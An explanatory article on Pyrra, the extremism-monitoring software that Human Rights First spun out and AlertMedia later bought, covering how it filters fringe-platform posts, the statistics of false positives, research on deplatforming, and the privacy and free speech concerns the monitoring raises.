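Chang said on NeedleStack that Extremist Explorer had detected an increase in chatter across its platforms before the attack. As he watched people stream into the Capitol, he thought he was about to start something new. On January 7 and in the weeks that followed, the board of Human Rights First asked him how he planned to share the technology with companies and the government, "because clearly signals were missed".

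Other researchers saw the same increase. Jared Holt of the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab said in PBS's *How the U.S. Capitol Attack Highlights the Challenges* that users of pro-Trump forums had discussed bringing weapons to Washington and using large crowds to overwhelm the police. But he told NPR, in a report carried by South Carolina Public Radio (2021), that there had been no formal plan or specific time, and that the attack still surprised him.

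Holt's surprise shows why a rise in threatening posts is not enough to forecast violence. An analyst would also need to know how often similar rises had led to violence and how often they had led to nothing. Chang's March 2021 article includes one case that led to nothing. The further attacks that people feared after January 6 had not happened, although the heavy guard at the Capitol may have prevented them. Chang wrote that researchers had warned of violence before January 6, but he did not claim, in the article or on the podcast, that Extremist Explorer had predicted the attack.

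Human Rights First gave a different reason for the spin-out when it announced Pyrra on December 7, 2021. It wrote that it had launched a venture-backed company to raise the money needed to expand the tool quickly. *New enterprise uses machine learning to detect extremism across online platforms* (2021) does not mention January 6 or a request from the board. The two accounts are compatible, since the board could have asked for a plan in January and settled on outside investment later. A charity cannot sell shares in itself, so a separate company was a natural way to bring in investors. But the account of the board's request comes only from Chang, who gave it while promoting the company.

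The change was also gradual. In March 2021 Human Rights First was still inviting researchers to apply for Extremist Explorer, and in August Chang was still its chief technology officer. In October, Breen told a Department of Homeland Security forum that the most dangerous activity of violent white nationalists had left conventional social media (Human Rights First, 2021). InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, lists Eric Curwin, a former Army captain, and Rebecca Jones, a former Airbus executive, as Chang's co-founders. Chang stayed on at Human Rights First as a senior adviser. The Anti-Defamation League's Center on Extremism, an early user of the technology, endorsed the new company at its launch.

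## How does Pyrra work, and what became of it?

Pyrra's software collects public posts from lightly moderated websites, keeps those about subjects a client has chosen, and ranks them by how violent or hateful they seem, so a person has to read only the few at the top. AlertMedia bought the company in April 2025 and now sells this kind of monitoring to corporate security teams. Filtering by subject first makes good statistical sense, but the companies' announcements include no accuracy figures.

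### From a billion posts to a handful

On NeedleStack, Chang described the software as a funnel. At the top, Pyrra collected close to 100 million posts a week, kept them all and made them searchable. Chang thought the most important sources for researchers were the anonymous forum 4chan and public channels on the messaging service Telegram. He also recommended Disqus, which runs the comment sections of many news sites, since these are tedious to check one by one. Pyrra no longer collected from Twitter, which Extremist Explorer had covered. Even on the smaller platforms, it collected only part of the traffic. Chang told ProPublica in 2022 that the thousands of Telegram channels it tracked were "just a drop in the bucket".

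Next, the software picks out posts on the client's subject. A company might enter its chief executive's name, variations on its brand name and the location of its headquarters. A researcher might enter a narrative, such as a conspiracy theory about vaccines, and the software scores how closely each post resembles it. Chang did not explain how it measures resemblance. A common method turns each text into a list of numbers, giving texts with similar meanings similar numbers, so a search can find the same idea in different words. Such a search would also find posts that mock or debunk the theory.

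Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, then score the posts for violence, hate and offensiveness. They usually learn from examples that people have labelled, and they can score a figure of speech as if it were literal, so "my boss will kill me if this is late" may count as a threat. The client sorts the posts by score, reads the highest-scoring ones and decides whether any justify a closer look at the author.

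Chang's reason for narrowing the subject first was the number of false positives, harmless posts that the system wrongly flags. He said that even an AI that is 99% accurate would return millions of them from a billion posts. The table shows the calculation for a classifier that correctly labels 99% of threats and 99% of harmless posts. The numbers of threats and the size of the filtered set are illustrative and do not come from Chang.

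| | All posts | After filtering by subject |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1 billion | 50,000 |
| Real threats (illustrative) | 10,000 | 50 |
| Real threats flagged | 9,900 | About 50 |
| Harmless posts flagged | About 10 million | About 500 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 0.1% | About 9% |

Without the filter, an analyst would read about a thousand flagged posts for every real threat. With it, the analyst would read about eleven.

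The improvement comes from raising the concentration of threats from 1 in 100,000 posts to 1 in 1,000. Having fewer posts would not be enough, because a random 50,000 would contain half a threat on average, and still only 0.1% of the flags would be right. The filter therefore does little for a client whose name comes up constantly in harmless conversation. Neil Spencer, an AlertMedia vice-president, described such a client in the company's 2026 podcast episode *Detect Emerging Threats With Social Intelligence*. Ordinary keyword searches for the client, a carmaker, returned almost nothing but irrelevant posts. Spencer said that more precise searches and the filters for violence and hate found the relevant posts, but he gave no figures.

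Filtering also loses some threats. Most of the 9,950 that it removes in the example are aimed at people unconnected with this client. But it may also remove a threat that refers to the chief executive only by a nickname, which then never reaches the classifier.

The roughly 550 flagged posts are also far more than the "handful" that Chang described. A client could set a stricter cutoff that flagged only 0.1% of harmless posts, or about 50 false alarms, but this would usually miss more threats. If it caught 40 of the 50 real threats, the analyst would have 90 posts to read, 44% of them real threats, and would never see the ten threats it missed.

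It is not known how Pyrra's real classifiers compare with these figures. In a proper test, people would label a random sample of posts, including ones the software had not flagged, without seeing its scores. This would take a lot of work because threats are rare. Even if 1 post in 1,000 were a threat, the sample would need 100,000 posts to include about 100 threats. The test would also measure only whether the software recognises threatening language. Predicting violence is a separate and much harder problem, because most people who post threats never act on them.

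A.C. Thompson, who reports on extremists for ProPublica and PBS Frontline, spoke favourably of Pyrra at a journalism conference in 2024, saying he paid for it to help find "the posts that matter", according to GIJN's *Investigative Tips for Safely Tracking Far-Right Extremist Chatter*. He also recommended Open Measures, an open-source tool that searches many of the same sites. Reporters can tell whether a tool saves them time, but they can't easily notice the threats it misses.

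### Who decides what counts as disinformation?

Chang told ProPublica that Pyrra used machine learning to detect violent threats, hate speech and disinformation, and Human Rights First had described the software similarly at its launch. On NeedleStack, however, he said that Pyrra left it to clients to judge what was disinformation.

The second answer is closer to how the software works. A program that measures resemblance can find posts that repeat a claim, but someone must already know that the claim is false. If a company entered an accurate rumour about a defect in its own product, the software would find the people telling the truth just as easily.

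Pyrra built the classifiers, so it had to decide what counts as hateful. Authentic8, which produces the podcast, was therefore too generous when it called Pyrra's method a "more objective approach" in an article about the interview. Pyrra also published reports on subjects its staff chose. InfluenceWatch lists two from early 2022. One linked Senator Josh Hawley's attacks on Ketanji Brown Jackson, then a Supreme Court nominee, to a wave of posts accusing her of sympathy with paedophiles. The other played down fears of a truckers' protest at the Super Bowl because there was little talk of it online.

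InfluenceWatch also wrote that Pyrra seemed to investigate only right-wing extremism. The examples Chang and the press gave in 2022 mostly fit that description. Pyrra chose sites with little moderation, and many of those attract the American right. A company searching for its own name would see threats posted there by people of any politics, but it would miss threats on sites that Pyrra did not collect from. The choice of sites can skew the results even if the classifiers treat all posts alike.

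### Did bans push extremists to the fringe?

Chang argues that small sites are worth watching because bans sent extremists there and their false stories later return to the large platforms. There is good evidence that users move when they lose a platform, but much less that false stories usually spread from small sites to large ones.

Parler's shutdown provides the clearest evidence of movement between platforms. The site went offline on January 11, 2021, after Amazon stopped hosting it, and stayed down for several weeks. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro et al., 2023) used panels tracking the online activity of 112,705 people to compare changes in the behaviour of active Parler users with changes in a comparison group. The shutdown raised the users' probability of being active on other fringe platforms on a given day by 10.9 percentage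 points on computers and 15.9 points on phones. Their total activity on fringe sites did not fall.

But these people were already using a fringe site, so the study does not show that bans on Twitter or Facebook create new fringe users. The study also seems at odds with an article from the Social Science Research Council, which reports that several core far-right websites, including the Daily Stormer, lost more than half their traffic after deplatforming. Both can be true, since a site's lost visitors may have gone elsewhere. The article's author also doubts that lower traffic means success, because far-right figures had already gained so much power online.

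Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the Capitol attack. In *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, McCabe and colleagues (2024) followed more than 500,000 users and found that misinformation fell among both the removed accounts and their followers. They could not tell how much of the fall the removals had caused, because the attack also changed what people were posting. The result still supports Chang's view that moderation on a large platform makes it harder for false stories to spread there, but it does not show where the removed users went.

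Neither study tests whether stories return. Chang's main example, which he gave to ProPublica, was the false story that antifa, a loose left-wing movement, was responsible for the Capitol attack. He said that users of alternative platforms began pushing it on January 7 and that better-known figures such as Tucker Carlson then amplified it. But Representative Matt Gaetz had already repeated the story on the House floor on the night of January 6, citing a newspaper report, so it did not need long on small platforms to reach Congress.

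Researchers would need a large sample of false stories, with a record of where each first appeared, to find out how often such stories take the route Chang described. Pyrra could not have done this with its collection in 2022 because it did not cover Twitter or Facebook. Tracing famous stories back to 4chan is misleading because it leaves out the stories that began there and never spread. Spencer said in 2026 that conversations move in both directions, which is a weaker claim than Chang's and probably safer.

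### Chang's warnings about online threats

In July 2024 Chang spoke at HOPE, a hackers' conference in New York. In his abstract, *Addressing Online Threats*, he promised case studies of how online content motivates people ranging from white nationalists to mass shooters, and a discussion of how AI helps to deal with such threats. The abstract presents AI as a means of detection and does not mention AI-generated posts. When the hosts of NeedleStack asked about the role of algorithms in both the rise of extremism and the fight against it, Chang talked only about detection.

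AI-generated text could still make his method less accurate. If it doubled the number of harmless posts on a client's subject, false alarms would double while the number of real threats stayed the same. In the earlier example, the share of correct flags would fall from about 9% to about 5%.

Chang was more cautious about the causes of extremism with NeedleStack than with ProPublica. He told NeedleStack that pandemic isolation had probably driven people to social media, but he called part of this anecdotal and said that neither the pandemic nor social media alone was to blame. In the ProPublica interview, he agreed that social media was an accelerator of "societal disintegration".

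The journalist Brian Reed devoted an episode of the podcast Question Everything to Pyrra in December 2024 and brought Chang back the following May. In *From the Fringe Web to Real Life*, Reed (2025) asked which fringe stories might soon affect the wider world. Chang was especially worried about violent rhetoric against one group, which Reed's summary does not name. It had been "topping the charts" in recent weeks. Such a ranking, like the chatter before January 6, shows what people are angry about but not how likely violence is.

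### Funding, scale and the sale

Pyrra launched its platform in early 2022 with $1.3 million in funding, according to ProPublica. It had no office, and its staff worked remotely from North America and Europe. InfluenceWatch reports that Pyrra charged individuals $110 a month and businesses up to $5,000 a year in 2022.

Pyrra's early clients included non-profits that investigated domestic extremism, the anti-vaccine movement and anti-trans rhetoric. InfluenceWatch also calls Pyrra a Defense Department contractor, citing a page on the federal contracting website, but gives no value for the work. The New York Times cited Pyrra's data in the autumn of 2022 on conspiracy theories about the assault on Paul Pelosi, the husband of the Speaker of the House. NBC News cited its data on "mule watchers", people who watched voting sites for supposed carriers of illegal ballots.

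The companies have described the size of the operation in different units, so the last column converts each figure to a yearly rate.

| Date | Sources | Volume, as the company gave it | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 20 | About 100 million posts a week | About 5.2 billion |
| April 2025 | More than 45 | More than 3 billion conversations a year | More than 3 billion |
| September 2025 | More than 45 | More than 10 million posts a day | More than 3.7 billion |
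| July 2026 | More than 65 | More than 15 million records a day | More than 5.5 billion |

By these figures, the number of sources more than doubled between 2022 and April 2025, while the yearly volume fell by up to two fifths. The drop may come from a difference in units, because a "conversation" could contain several posts. Pyrra may also have lost access to a large source or stopped keeping material of little use. The numbers are company claims about how much the software reads, and they don't directly measure how well it finds threats.

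AlertMedia (2025) announced its purchase of Pyrra on April 3, 2025, without giving a price. By then Pyrra covered mainstream platforms as well as fringe ones. Chang became AlertMedia's vice-president of digital intelligence solutions, and his co-founder Eric Curwin, Pyrra's chief technology officer, also took a leadership role. AlertMedia promised a combined product later that year.

That product was almost certainly Social Intelligence, which AlertMedia (2025) launched in September. The launch announcement does not mention Pyrra, but the timing, purpose and number of sources all match. Social Intelligence added AI summaries of what people are saying and a tool that helps clients write complicated searches. In July 2026 AlertMedia (2026) expanded it again, with more sources and a direct link to the system security teams use to assign and track threats.

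AlertMedia made Curwin its first chief AI officer in May 2026 (AlertMedia, 2026), and he spoke for Social Intelligence in the July announcement. Chang's position is less clear. The last dated confirmation of his job is Reed's May 2025 podcast, and AlertMedia's main announcements about the product since then quote other executives, though this does not show that he has left.

### Privacy and free speech

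Pyrra and AlertMedia collect publicly available posts, a point Chang emphasised to ProPublica. The privacy objection is that collecting the posts changes what other people can do with them. Someone who writes under different names on several forums may expect each post to reach a small audience and soon disappear, but Pyrra kept every post it collected and let clients search them all at once.

The objection has become stronger since the sale. AlertMedia's *Enhanced Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a process in which an analyst who sees a worrying post looks up the username and gets an AI summary of possible threat indicators. The analyst can then build a "Digital Footprint" that links the person's accounts and past posts across platforms. This may help distinguish a dangerous person from someone having a bad day, but a single false alarm can also lead a company to examine years of a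 harmless person's writing.

Spencer answered on the AlertMedia podcast that the company does not take personally identifying information into the platform. He said the tool was for a first assessment of a threat and was not a full investigative platform. These limits reduce the problem but don't remove it, because linked accounts and old posts can reveal who somebody is even if the database contains no names.

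The monitoring also raises a free speech problem. Pyrra began as a way to find violent extremists, but AlertMedia also offers to find "potentially damaging rhetoric" about brands, and Spencer called negative sentiment a useful threat indicator. Customers or employees who criticise a company are usually not dangerous, and they may say less once they learn that its security department is reading their posts. AlertMedia can reply that it removes no posts and that its clients decide what to do, but this leaves companies to protect their own lawful critics.

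Government clients raise a further concern because constitutional limits on restricting speech do apply to them. Authentic8 wrote that Pyrra's model alerts government agencies and the police. The article is weak evidence of how the system worked, because Chang did not describe such alerts in the interview it was based on, and it gives the wrong year for the Capitol attack.

Chang told NeedleStack that Pyrra had received threats as it became better known, and that he and his colleagues had removed their details from data brokers, which trade in personal information. He had no Facebook or Instagram account. He warned other investigators that people could use the same search techniques against them.
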